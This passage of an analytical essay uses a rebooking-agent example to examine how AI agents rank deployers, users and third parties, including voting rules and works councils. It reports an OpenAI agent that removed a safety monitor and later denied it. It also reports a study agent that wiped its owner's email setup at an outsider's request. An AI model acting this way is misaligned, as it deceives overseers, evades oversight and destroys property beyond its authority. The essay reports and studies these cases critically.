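OpenAI gives an example similar to the last row. A user asks for a business trip to London and tells the agent to book everything through a saved account. The agent replies with the dates, the area of the hotel, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to go ahead. If the user agrees, it makes every booking without asking again. With the same approach, Ana would see the day and the fare before the agent booked anything, and would answer one question instead of several.

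Ben has less say. Suppose he has emailed Ana that he can't fly before the 21st, and the agent finds the email in her inbox. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives no authority to text that an agent retrieves with its tools, so Ben's email is not an instruction. The agent should still use it to work out what Ana wants, since she presumably wants a trip that Ben can join.

If Ana or the company still prefers the 19th, the rule about harming others beyond social norms may apply. But that rule is at the user level, so an explicit instruction from Ana or the company can override it. The agent apparently needs permission from one of them rather than from Ben, which leaves someone else to decide how much his interest in his own travel date counts. Ben would have a stronger position if the agent needed his agreement, or that of someone he had authorised.

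Ben cannot stop the agent either. The October revision added a root rule that models must cooperate when people with the proper authority want to monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞, but Ben does not have that authority.

If the agent simply obeyed Ben, it might also obey a stranger who signed an email "Ben", because it has no reliable way to tell the two apart. But OpenAI's 2025 rules let a higher-ranking party delegate authority to a source that would otherwise have none. The company could instruct its agent to accept each traveller's decision about their own dates, provided it had a way to confirm who was writing. Ben would then have a veto over his dates, but only for as long as the company allowed it.

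### Reasons for ranking by role

The most obvious advantage of ranking parties by role is predictability. A company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know that customers can't talk the model out of the company's instructions. A published ranking also lets outsiders tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", in the words of OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If an agent instead weighed everyone's interests in each case, its decisions would be hard to check, and it would usually have to make them knowing little about the people involved.

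OpenAI also argues that a developer would have too much power if it trained models to obey whichever instructions it thought best for society, because it would be deciding moral questions on a very large scale. That is a reasonable worry, but choosing a ranking is a moral decision too. A ranking that always follows the company produces C on every trip, although B has the lower total cost, and the developer who chose the ranking is partly responsible for that.

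Accountability is another argument for this order. Anthropic's constitution ranks Anthropic first because current laws and norms make the company responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not because it claims to be wiser than anyone else. Deployers also agree to usage policies and can lose their access, whereas the agent may know nothing about a user except what she types. This supports trusting a deployer's account of who its customers are. It gives less support to the deployer's instruction never to ask, because the deployer doesn't cover the losses from most of the resulting errors. A ranking based on accountability would give the deployer more authority over the setting if it had agreed to cover Ana's and Ben's losses.

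In 2025 OpenAI gave an economic reason for allowing deployers wide latitude, arguing that those who impose "overly restrictive rules" on users will be less competitive. Users will notice if a recipe app refuses to discuss anything but recipes. They are much less likely to notice that an agent has been instructed not to consult them, and OpenAI acknowledged that users may be unaware of the deployer's messages. These are the conditions for a "market for lemons", in which competition fails to reward quality because buyers can't observe it. Competition for users also does very little to protect third parties affected by the agent.

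### The developer's own interests

The companies that write these rankings have commercial interests in them. Deployers pay for access to the models and want products that follow their instructions. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. It also forbids models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. This rule addresses the most blatant conflict of interest, but a deployer may still use the agent to promote its own products, as the example of the shop shows.

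The ranking may still be right. An independent body might also put deployers above users, because a deployer has to be able to build a tutor that pupils can't switch off. But it might well make an exception for a user who asks to be consulted before the agent spends her money, since that request does little harm to the deployer's product. OpenAI has less reason to make that exception, because its customers are the deployers, not users like Ana.

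People outside the companies have little influence over the text. OpenAI reports that anyone on its staff can propose changes to the Model Spec, that dozens of people have written parts of it, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The company also collects public comments and has run exercises to gather public input. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking people where they disagree with the new version. But outsiders can only comment, and OpenAI decides what to do with their comments.

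In the October revision, OpenAI moved the principle that agents should control their side effects from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that, according to the AI model he consulted, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. That seems right when the side effects fall on the user, who could always have given the agent a larger budget or a wider task. It is less clearly right for third parties such as Ben. While the principle was at the root level, neither Ana nor the company could tell the agent to stop looking for the option that disrupted Ben least. Now either of them can, within the limits of the other root rules, such as the one against breaking the law.

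Anthropic's position is open to the same objection. Anthropic concedes in its constitution that a wiser, better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and under less commercial pressure. The admission is unusually candid, but it gives nobody outside Anthropic any power to change the order in which Claude ranks people.

### Whether models follow the ranking

Ana's result also depends on whether the model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec and gives four reasons. Training can lag behind changes to the text, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, it can't cover every situation, and a model can learn to do the right thing for a reason that fails in new circumstances. Constantin mentions a serious case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which an OpenAI agent removed a monitor meant for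 safety and later denied it. That agent interfered with a control that belonged to the party at the top of the ranking, rather than choosing between a deployer and a user.

In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests it had designed to check how well models follow its own rules, the Model Spec. The tests include a few examples for as many of the Spec's claims as possible. Newer models did better, although a small part of the improvement came from judging older models by rules written after their training.

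Researchers have also tested direct conflicts between instructions. Zhang and colleagues' *IHEval* (2025) contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks. Every model they tried did much worse when instructions conflicted than when they agreed, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng and colleagues gave six models simple contradictory demands, such as about format. The models often preferred one kind of demand to another, whoever had made it. Claims of authority, expertise or majority agreement influenced them more than the labels separating the deployer's instructions from the user's.

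Both studies tested models that are now well out of date, so their failure rates probably don't apply to the models of late 2026. A more lasting limitation is that conflicts about format are easy to score but provide only weak evidence about disputes over autonomy. A model that reliably answers in the deployer's preferred language might still, 40 steps into a task, make a payment without asking first as it was supposed to. Neither study tests whether a model protects someone who, like Ben, has given it no instruction.

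Suppose the company tells its agent to use B, but one time in ten the agent skips the question and behaves as it would under C. The error rate becomes 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5% = 2.3%, and Ben's expected loss rises from 2 euros to 2.30. If the agent skipped the question half the time, he would expect to lose 3.50. The company can prevent this by putting the checkpoint outside the model, for instance in a payment system that rejects any purchase without a confirmation code from Ana. In 2025 OpenAI recommended recording an agent's permitted tools, maximum cost and deadline in a structured form, so that the platform could enforce them.

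### An agent that protected an outsider's secret

Agents can also give outsiders too much authority. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave AI agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to a chat service. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, and some tried to make them misbehave. The study describes eleven cases in detail.

In one of them, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a secret and asked it to keep the secret from others, including by deleting the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, and it eventually wiped its own email setup. This broke its owner's mail system but did not protect the secret, because the email was still on the mail provider's server.

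The agent had good reason to care about the secret, since both developers want models to consider the interests of people who aren't their principals, and keeping a confidence is an ordinary way to do so. Its mistake was to treat an outsider's request as enough reason to destroy its owner's property, when it could have refused or asked the owner first. Setting B would have required it to ask, because wiping the system was hard to reverse. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

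A rebooking agent could fail Ben by giving outsiders too much authority or too little. If it obeyed them as readily as this agent did, an email from Ben, or from someone pretending to be him, could make it cancel Ana's hotel. An agent that ignored outsiders altogether would book Ben on the 19th even after reading that he can't fly before the 21st. Showing Ana his email before paying would avoid both mistakes, unless the company has told the agent never to ask her.

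## Collective decision rules and multi-stakeholder alignment

An instruction hierarchy resolves a dispute by ranking the parties, so the travel company outranks Ana, and Ben has no rank. Instead, each party could state a preference, and a fixed procedure called a social choice rule could combine these preferences into one decision. Elections are the familiar example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also includes courts, committees and expert panels in the field.

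Some researchers want rules of this kind to govern AI systems. Such a rule would determine the rebooking agent's setting from everybody's preferences, including Ben's, instead of leaving the choice to the company or Ana.

### Why a majority picks B

If each party votes for its favourite setting, A, B and C tie with one vote each. Comparing the settings two at a time breaks the tie. Ana and the company prefer B to A, and Ana and Ben prefer B to C, so B beats each alternative by two votes to one.

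This happens because the settings lie on a line from most to least supervision, and each party likes a setting less the further it is from that party's favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, the median favourite, the middle one when all the favourites are put in order, beats every other option in a majority vote. Here the median is B, which also has the lowest total cost, at 5.0 euros against 10.5 for A and 7.5 for C.

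Preferences are not always single-peaked. Suppose that under B the company must pay to hold a fare until Ana answers, which costs it 4 euros instead of 1. Under A she is at her phone throughout and answers at once. The company's expected cost is then 4.2 euros under B, 3.1 under A and 0.5 under C, so it likes B least. Ben and the company now prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ana and the company prefer C to A. Every setting loses to another, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result. If the parties first vote between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, B wins and then loses to A.

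### Votes and stakes

With the original costs, majority voting and total cost both select B, but only because Ana has one companion. If she travels with *n* companions who each have Ben's costs, the total is 9.5 + *n* euros under A, 3 + 2*n* under B and 2.5 + 5*n* under C.

| Fellow travellers | Majority's choice | Total cost of A, in euros | Total cost of B, in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 10.5 | **5.0** |
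| 2 | Tie between A and B | 11.5 | **7.0** |
| 3 | A | 12.5 | **9.0** |
| 6 | A | 15.5 | **15.0** |
| 7 | A | **16.5** | 17.0 |

With three to six companions, the majority chooses A even though B costs less in total. Moving from B to A saves each companion 1 euro but costs Ana 4.60 euros and the company 1.90. The vote records which setting each person prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them.

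Giving more votes to people with more at stake can still select the more expensive setting. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. Suppose each party's votes equal the difference between its best and worst setting, which is 4.6 for Ana, 2.6 for the company and 4 for each companion. With two companions, the supporters of A have 8 votes out of 15.2, so A wins outright, although B is 4.50 euros cheaper. Equal votes would at least have produced a tie. A wins because the weights count a companion's whole stake, most of which lies in avoiding C. Between A and B, a companion has only 1 euro at stake. Setting new weights for each pair of options would fix this, but voting with those weights amounts to adding up the costs.

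A rule that picks the setting with the lowest total cost selects B for up to six companions. But, as with the deployer's appeal to combined results, a low total doesn't help Ben unless somebody compensates him for his losses. The rule also rewards exaggeration. Ben could get A by claiming that a missed trip would cost him 700 euros instead of 100, since any claim above 650 gives A the lowest reported total. The company could get C by claiming that waiting for Ana under B costs it 4 euros instead of 1.

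One remedy is to charge people for what their answers cost everyone else, as the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971. Without Ben, the rule would choose C, which costs Ana and the company a total of 2.50 euros, compared with 3 euros for B and 9.50 euros for A. Ben would therefore pay 50 cents if his answer changed the choice to B and 7 euros if it changed the choice to A. Since A is worth only 1 euro more to him than B, he would have no reason to exaggerate. But he would have to pay 50 cents for protection from a risk that other people impose on him, which seems unfair.

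### Rules that reward honest answers

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that don't rely on chance and have at least three possible outcomes. If voters may rank the options in any order, either one voter always decides the result or a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting her preferences. Gibbard's version also covers rules under which voters submit more than a ranking, such as an amount in euros. The theorem applies to a choice among as few as three autonomy settings.

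If preferences are always single-peaked, the theorem doesn't apply and the median is safe from strategic voting. Ben already votes for A, so he can't vote for anything more extreme. If he voted for C instead, the median would move to C, which he likes least. Ana gets her favourite by voting honestly. The company is at the other end of the line from Ben, and the same reasoning applies to it.

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies every rule that has this advantage, asks voters only for their favourite option, treats them all alike and never picks an option when everyone would prefer another. Each takes the median after adding some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of voters. With Ana, Ben and the company voting, a designer could add up to two. Two fixed ballots for A would let any party that wants A have it, which gives Ben his veto. Two for C would let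 the company get its choice. One at each end would give the ordinary median.

Fixed ballots can also offset a large group's advantage. If Ana has three companions, two fixed ballots for B make the ballots A, A, A, B, B, B, C, and the median is B again. No voter can gain by lying, but whoever chooses the fixed ballots may largely determine the outcome before anyone votes.

These results apply to options on a single line. An autonomy setting also includes the scope of the agent's actions and the power to stop it, and someone might want few checkpoints but a broad right to interrupt. Moulin thought it would be difficult to extend the results to two dimensions. The parties could vote on each part separately, but this works badly if what they want from one part depends on the others, as when Ana would accept fewer checkpoints only if she can stop the agent.

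### The voting rule inside AI training

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train AI models, though they seldom describe it as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the AI model to give answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible scoring model, this method ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

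In the rebooking example, B gets 4 points, C gets 3 and A gets 2. If the company adds two variants of C, each slightly worse for everyone than C, then B gets 8 points and C gets 9. C wins, even though nobody has changed their mind and a majority still prefers B to C. Halpern and colleagues think this weakness is especially relevant to language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer.

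People can gain by exaggerating here too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that when people's choices reveal how strongly they feel, anyone can pull the model further their way by answering as if they felt more strongly than they do, and exaggerating more always helps them more. This incentive disappears if the answers show only which option a person prefers.

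In 2020 Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues described "multi-principal assistance games", in which a robot infers what several people want by watching them work, then acts to maximise their total benefit. If people get enough of their reward from their own work, they lose more than they gain by pretending to have other preferences. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. This project, called Collective Constitutional AI, gave the public a say in how a chatbot should behave in general, but not in how much an agent may do alone when its actions affect a particular person.

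### Testing an AI system as a voting rule

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose treating the whole AI system as a social choice function. It takes an input X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of *n* stakeholders, and returns an output Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ). Their example is a chatbot that helps school pupils find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and each of eight institutions wants to be featured prominently.

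This framing lets outsiders test a system with standards that voting theorists already use. One is participation, which requires that stating a preference never leave a stakeholder worse off than staying silent. Another is Pareto efficiency, which rules out an output if some alternative would be better for at least one stakeholder and worse for none. A real system will sometimes fail these tests, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often. They also suggest checking whether stakeholders prefer the output the system gives when it ignores everyone's preferences, which would mean that consulting them had made things worse.

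The tests can show that a procedure is bad, but they often don't determine which setting to choose. Settings A, B and C are each some stakeholder's first choice, so all three are Pareto efficient. Equal treatment of stakeholders is also an uncertain guide, because some have more at stake than others and because a system could treat them all equally by ignoring everyone.

Bachmann and colleagues do not count the company that controls the system as a stakeholder, because it already decides what the system does. In the rebooking agent's case, Ben votes for A and Ana votes for B, so excluding the company leaves a tie that its vote would have broken in favor of B. Leaving the company out prevents it from having both control and a vote, but someone should still account for its waiting costs.

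Voting on each trip would also be wasteful. B saves the three parties 2.50 euros compared with C, but they would lose all of that if voting took each of them a euro's worth of time. Bachmann and colleagues expect complex votes to be infeasible while a system is running, and propose that people agree on principles or thresholds beforehand. For numerical thresholds they suggest medians, which limit the influence of extreme demands. Suppose Ben would accept an error rate of at most 1%, Ana 3% and the company 6%. The median is 3%, so B qualifies and C does not. The company could apply that limit to thousands of trips, and switch to C without a new vote if C's error rate fell below 3%.

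### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues address the problem that a low total can hide a large loss for one person. They describe each choice by measurable features, such as how long two kidney patients have waited and how many years of life each would gain, and each person gives each feature a weight. The system's "impact" is the average amount by which its choices shift the features, compared with choosing by coin toss. A person's welfare is the sum of her weight for each feature multiplied by the impact on it, or *Uₙ* = *θₙ* · *ψ*, where *θₙ* stands for her weights and *ψ* for the impact.

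Because this formula is a weighted sum with fixed weights, a designer can guarantee a minimum level of welfare for one person (*Uₙ* ≥ *bₙ*) or for a group and still find the best system with standard methods. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that adding these guarantees is equivalent to maximising a total that gives more weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimums.

For example, suppose Ben's expected loss may not exceed 1.50 euros per trip. The cheapest way to meet this limit is to run A on half the trips and B on the other half. The total cost rises from 5.0 to 7.75 euros, so cutting Ben's loss by 50 cents costs Ana and the company 3.25 euros. A designer would choose the same mixture by counting every euro Ben loses as 6.50. People can use this calculation to see what they would pay for the limit, but it doesn't show whether that is too much.

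Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several rules on data from real people's choices. One was random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but it doesn't account for how strongly people feel. For the rebooking agent, it would cost an average of 7.67 euros per trip, compared with 5.0 for B. The table shows how much welfare the rule lost in each dataset relative to the highest possible total. The majority margin is the average gap between the majority and minority shares on a choice.

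| What people chose between | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients waiting for a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Groups a self-driving car could spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Getting honest answers required a larger sacrifice where people disagreed more. In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, random dictatorship, standard training and even the option with the highest total welfare each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because protecting a small number of people substantially reduced everyone else's welfare.

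These people were mostly judging what should happen to others. When someone "loses" in the kidney data, the system has decided against her opinion, but she hasn't been refused a kidney. A floor would therefore protect Ben only if the designer had measured Ben's own losses, which companies often don't see. The method also assumes that the designer knows which features matter and which choices the system will face. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors has considerable power, but they don't settle who that should be.

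### Aligned with whom?

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI system is aligned only to some degree and with particular people, and may be badly misaligned with others. An agent running under C serves the company well and Ben badly, so calling it aligned is uninformative without saying with whom.

LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who build, deploy, regulate or use a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. LaCroix expects the worst conflicts where the two groups don't overlap. This fits Ben's position, but the distinction puts Ana and the company in the same group, which hides their dispute over B and C.

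LaCroix also doubts that a fair procedure is enough. Even if everyone accepts the procedure, the system's formal goal may not match what people want, and some of them may lack the information to judge it. A small misstatement could change the result of the median vote on the rebooking agent. Ana sides with the company if she believes C's error rate is below 4.5%, so if the company reports 4% instead of the true 5%, C wins by two votes to one even though everyone votes honestly. A vote on autonomy settings therefore needs error rates from someone other than the company.

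### Who gets a vote

All these rules can only be applied once somebody has decided who may vote. In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that a group cannot make this decision democratically from the start, because a vote on who belongs requires an earlier decision about who may take part in it, and so on without end. Current proposals face the same problem. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic process to decide how much weight each group gets, for instance through a council advised by experts, but somebody would have to choose the council.

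One proposed solution, the all-affected principle, gives a vote to everyone whose interests the decision affects, but who is affected depends on which option wins. Over 10,000 rebookings, about five strangers such as Dora would lose their flights under C and about one would under B. About four of them would therefore be harmed only if C won, so nobody can list the voters before the vote. Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything.

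That is a good reason not to apply the principle literally, but it doesn't justify leaving Dora out. She could be represented without being identified. The simplest way would be to add a fixed ballot for A on behalf of strangers, but that would give her as much influence as Ben, even though C costs her only 4 cents more than B. Adding her expected losses to the total cost would give her too little influence, since a few cents would almost never change the result.

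A panel of travellers chosen by lot might do better. Its members could ask how the agent confuses bookings and insist on a simple fix, such as matching the booking code, which a vote between A, B and C would never produce. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent the public where decisions need technical knowledge. A passengers' association could also collect complaints over time and notice a pattern that no single victim would see. But it might have its own priorities, and Dora could not vote its leaders out unless she were a member.

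*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a travel recommendation service in which separate AI agents represent the traveller, businesses such as hotels, and third parties such as residents worried about overcrowding. Each agent ranks the possible recommendations, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The agents can't see one another's instructions, which should make strategic voting harder. People would state their concerns only once, in surveys or interviews, so holding a vote on every request would be practical. But the design has not yet been tested as a working service, and an agent can represent residents only as well as its instructions allow. That would be a problem if the travel company, whose interests conflict with the residents', wrote those instructions.

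### German works councils

German employees already elect works councils that vote on workplace technology on their behalf. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any software capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Much office software records who did what, so councils have a say over many AI tools.

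If the two sides can't agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation board with equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. The chair votes only if the first ballot produces no majority. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement.

Suppose a clerk must approve 200 of an agent's payments an hour. If the software records her approvals, the council can refuse the software unless that number is reduced. On the panel that sets the limit, the employer's two members want 200, the council's two want 40 and the chair thinks 90 is reasonable. If each side votes for whichever figure is closest to its own, the median, 90, wins, and the council would gain nothing by demanding 10 instead of 40. If the chair instead split the difference between the two demands, asking for 10 would lower the limit from 120 to 105. Whether a side gains by exaggerating its demand therefore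 depends on how the chair behaves.

Since 2021 the Act has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, and the employer normally pays for the expert. This partly solves the problem of voters who know only what the company tells them.

A works council's power over an AI agent depends on whether the employer can use it to monitor staff, not on how much the agent does alone. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they did there. Many smaller firms have no council. Where one exists, customers, job applicants and bystanders have no vote in it, so an agreement that suits both the employer and the staff could still be bad for them.

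Councils work partly because employees are easy to identify and deal with the same employer for years, but Ana's companions change with every trip. A standing passengers' council would be a closer equivalent than a vote among the people on each booking, and it could negotiate error limits for all the company's customers and their companions.

### What a vote cannot authorise

A serious objection to collective decision rules is that some matters are not for the group to decide. If Ana, the company and two other companions all voted to share Ben's medical details, their votes would not replace his consent. A welfare floor doesn't fully protect his claim to control those details either, because it guarantees him a level of welfare, not the right to refuse.

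The objection also protects Ana. When three companions outvote her and choose A, they decide that she must answer the agent's questions at every step, which costs her 6 euros in interruptions. They may ask her to do this, but being in the majority doesn't entitle them to her evening. If they want more checking, they could offer to do some of it themselves.

Giving each person control over their own affairs can also leave everyone with a worse result than they could have had, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970. Suppose the agent can send its questions to Ana, to Ben or to no one. Ana would prefer that it ask no one, but she would rather answer than leave it to Ben, who is careless with dates. Ben most wants Ana to answer, but would answer himself rather than have no one check. If each controls their own phone, Ana declines the questions and Ben accepts them, even though both would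 prefer Ana to answer. They could agree that Ana will answer in return for Ben buying dinner, for instance, but the travel company couldn't force that deal on Ana without taking away her control.

This is a drawback of personal rights, but not a good reason to let the group vote on everything. Most people would accept an occasional bad result to keep control of their medical records and their time. The objection also doesn't rule out collective decisions. Legislatures vote on what privacy law protects, and somebody has to decide how much error is tolerable on a shared trip. Neither Ana nor Ben has a right to decide that alone, so a vote on an error limit would be suitable, as long as it didn't cover Ben's dates or Ana's time.

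## Dividing the decision among the parties

A vote on an error limit can leave Ben to decide about his dates and Ana about her evening, because these are separate decisions. An autonomy setting combines many decisions, including what the agent may spend, whose seats it may change and who can stop it. No party has the best claim to make all of them, so perhaps each should make the ones where its claim is strongest.

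This view is attractive but vague until somebody says how to divide the parts. There are at least four possible rules:

1. The own-affairs rule: each party decides where only its own interests are at stake.
2. The range rule: the law sets minimum checkpoints, the deployer sets the most freedom it will offer, and the user chooses in between.
3. The caution rule: anyone may demand more caution, and nobody may demand less.
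4. The reversibility rule: the agent acts freely where people can undo an error, and must stop at a checkpoint where they cannot.

### The rules applied to the booking

For Ana and Ben's trip, the rules lead to different settings.

| Rule | Setting | Total cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Own affairs | None, because every setting affects all three parties | |
| Range, with no legal minimum | B, or C if Ana has to pay what B costs the company | 5.0 or 7.5 |
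| Range, if the agent must ask before an irreversible change to another person's booking | B | 5.0 |
| Caution | A | 10.5 |
| Reversibility | B, if the ticket is non-refundable | 5.0 |

Under the own-affairs rule, Ana chooses her seat and her spending limit, Ben chooses his seat, and the company decides how many staff to employ. These assignments are hard to object to, but they don't settle the dispute, because A, B and C each change what all three parties expect to lose. The day of travel also matters to both travellers, since they want to fly together. The own-affairs rule therefore has to be combined with another rule for choices that affect more than one party.

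The range rule settles the dispute. If the law requires no checkpoints and the company offers everything up to C, Ana picks B, which costs her least. The company could impose C on her under OpenAI's and Anthropic's instruction hierarchies, but it can't here because it controls only one end of the range. However, Ana's choice protects Ben only because B happens to be cheapest for her. If the company charged her the extra 70 cents that B costs it, B would cost her 2.50 euros and C would still cost her 2.00. She would switch to C, and Ben's expected loss would rise from 2 euros to 5. Since that price would be fair to Ana, only the legal minimum can protect Ben.

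Under the caution rule, Ben demands A and nobody may demand less caution, so the agent asks Ana before every step. This costs the three of them 10.5 euros, about twice as much as B. The rule rests on a sound idea, that people need a better reason to expose others to risk than to protect themselves from it. But it also lets people protect themselves by taking up other people's time, and even Dora, who expects to lose a cent, could insist on A.

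More supervision may not reduce errors either. Feng and colleagues point out that involving a user in a task too complex for her to follow can introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. A party that demands more checks in such a case makes the agent riskier.

A narrow legal minimum that requires the agent to ask before making an irreversible change to another person's booking works better. C breaks this rule whenever the agent buys Ben a non-refundable ticket. A and B both satisfy it, and Ana chooses B even if the company charges her the full cost of each setting. The minimum also leaves her free to choose C when she travels alone. C then costs her and the company a total of 2.50 euros and B costs them 3.00, so a law that required B on every trip would waste 50 cents on each solo trip.

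Legislators would have to specify whom the agent must ask. If Ben has left the arrangements to Ana, asking her is enough. Otherwise the agent should ask Ben, who would then control his own booking but not how often the agent disturbs Ana.

Under the reversibility rule, no party picks the setting. The agent may place a hold on a seat without asking but needs approval to buy a non-refundable ticket, which is how B works. It is hard to decide what counts as reversible. Safin and Balta judge this by how hard it is in practice to undo an action, so a draft or a pending record is reversible and a payment usually isn't. But the burden of undoing an action may fall on somebody else. Ana might be able to cancel a ticket for free within 24 hours, but by then Ben may have swapped shifts with a colleague.

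Somebody also has to notice the error in time. Suppose passengers can cancel free for 24 hours, and catch and undo a share *d* of errors in that time. If the agent asks first, the three parties expect to lose 2 euros in interruptions and waiting and 3(1 − *d*) euros in errors. If it books without asking, they expect to lose 7.5(1 − *d*) euros. Booking without asking is cheaper only if passengers catch more than about 56% of errors. If they catch 80%, Ben expects to lose 1 euro, as little as under A without a right to cancel, and nobody has to answer a question. But if nobody tells Ben about his new flight, he can't catch an error. An agent that acts freely because people can undo its actions should therefore promptly tell everyone whose booking it has changed.

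### Emergencies

The rules are harder to apply on the night of the storm, when Ana is asleep, the last seats are selling out and waiting for her would be worse for Ben than booking at once.

The caution rule gives the worst result here. Even if Ben is awake and desperate for a seat, he can't tell the agent to go ahead, because he would be asking for less caution. The rule prevents him from waiving a protection that exists for his benefit.

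A sensible version of the reversibility rule would compare the irreversible effects of acting with those of waiting. If the rule considered only the non-refundable ticket, it would also seem to require waiting, but losing the last seat can't be undone either. The agent should first try to place a hold, which avoids both committing to the ticket and losing the seat. If it can't, it should ask whichever traveller it can reach, and if nobody answers before the seats are likely to go, it should book what the travellers would most probably want.

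A legal minimum needs the same exception, but the company saves money whenever it doesn't have to ask, so it has a reason to treat ordinary cases as emergencies. If it treated a fifth of ordinary rebookings as urgent, Ben's expected loss would rise from 2 euros to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.60 euros. The exception should therefore apply only when waiting would harm the people the checkpoint protects. The company's waiting costs shouldn't count, and it should have to record why it didn't wait.

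### A competitor's demand for caution

Demands for caution can also be self-serving. Suppose an airline's own booking assistant asks customers for approval only before payment. The airline requires travel companies' agents to get approval for every step on its website, and says this will prevent fraud. Ana's expected cost is then 6.40 euros if she uses the travel company's agent and 1.80 if she uses the airline's, so she has a good reason to switch. Amazon has its own shopping agents, so it could have gained in a similar way from excluding Perplexity's assistant.

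The caution rule gives the airline everything it asks for. Rejecting demands that have an anticompetitive motive would be difficult, because motives are hard to prove and the airline may sincerely worry about fraud as well.

An easier test would be whether the airline demands the same from its own assistant, and whether the demand concerns losses that the airline itself would bear. The airline has to issue refunds and spend staff time on mistaken orders, so it may reasonably require every agent, including its own, to get confirmation before payment. It has no comparable interest in whether Ana approves each search. The reversibility rule gives the same result, because a non-refundable payment needs a checkpoint no matter who built the agent.

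Equal treatment isn't enough, because the airline could require a step that is easy for its own customers, who are already logged in, and tedious for everyone else. A regulator would have to look at how much the requirement burdens users of each agent, as well as at its wording.

### California's ban on driverless freeway trips

A decision by Californian regulators is a test of whether less autonomy protects outsiders. Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were blocking traffic on Interstate 280, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following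 series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

Waymo had already paused its freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). To return to freeways this time, it must show regulators that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, when Planetizen published *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

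Waymo also reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and found a similar reduction of 81% (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

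The 82% figure doesn't show that the DMV banned the safer driver, because it doesn't measure what the DMV was worried about. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and the company acknowledges that it has driven too few freeway miles to make a separate comparison. Crash statistics also leave out near misses, and a car might drive through several construction zones before it hits a worker. Three cars entered the same zone, which suggests a shared fault that other copies of the software could repeat. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so older miles may be a poor guide to the current ones.

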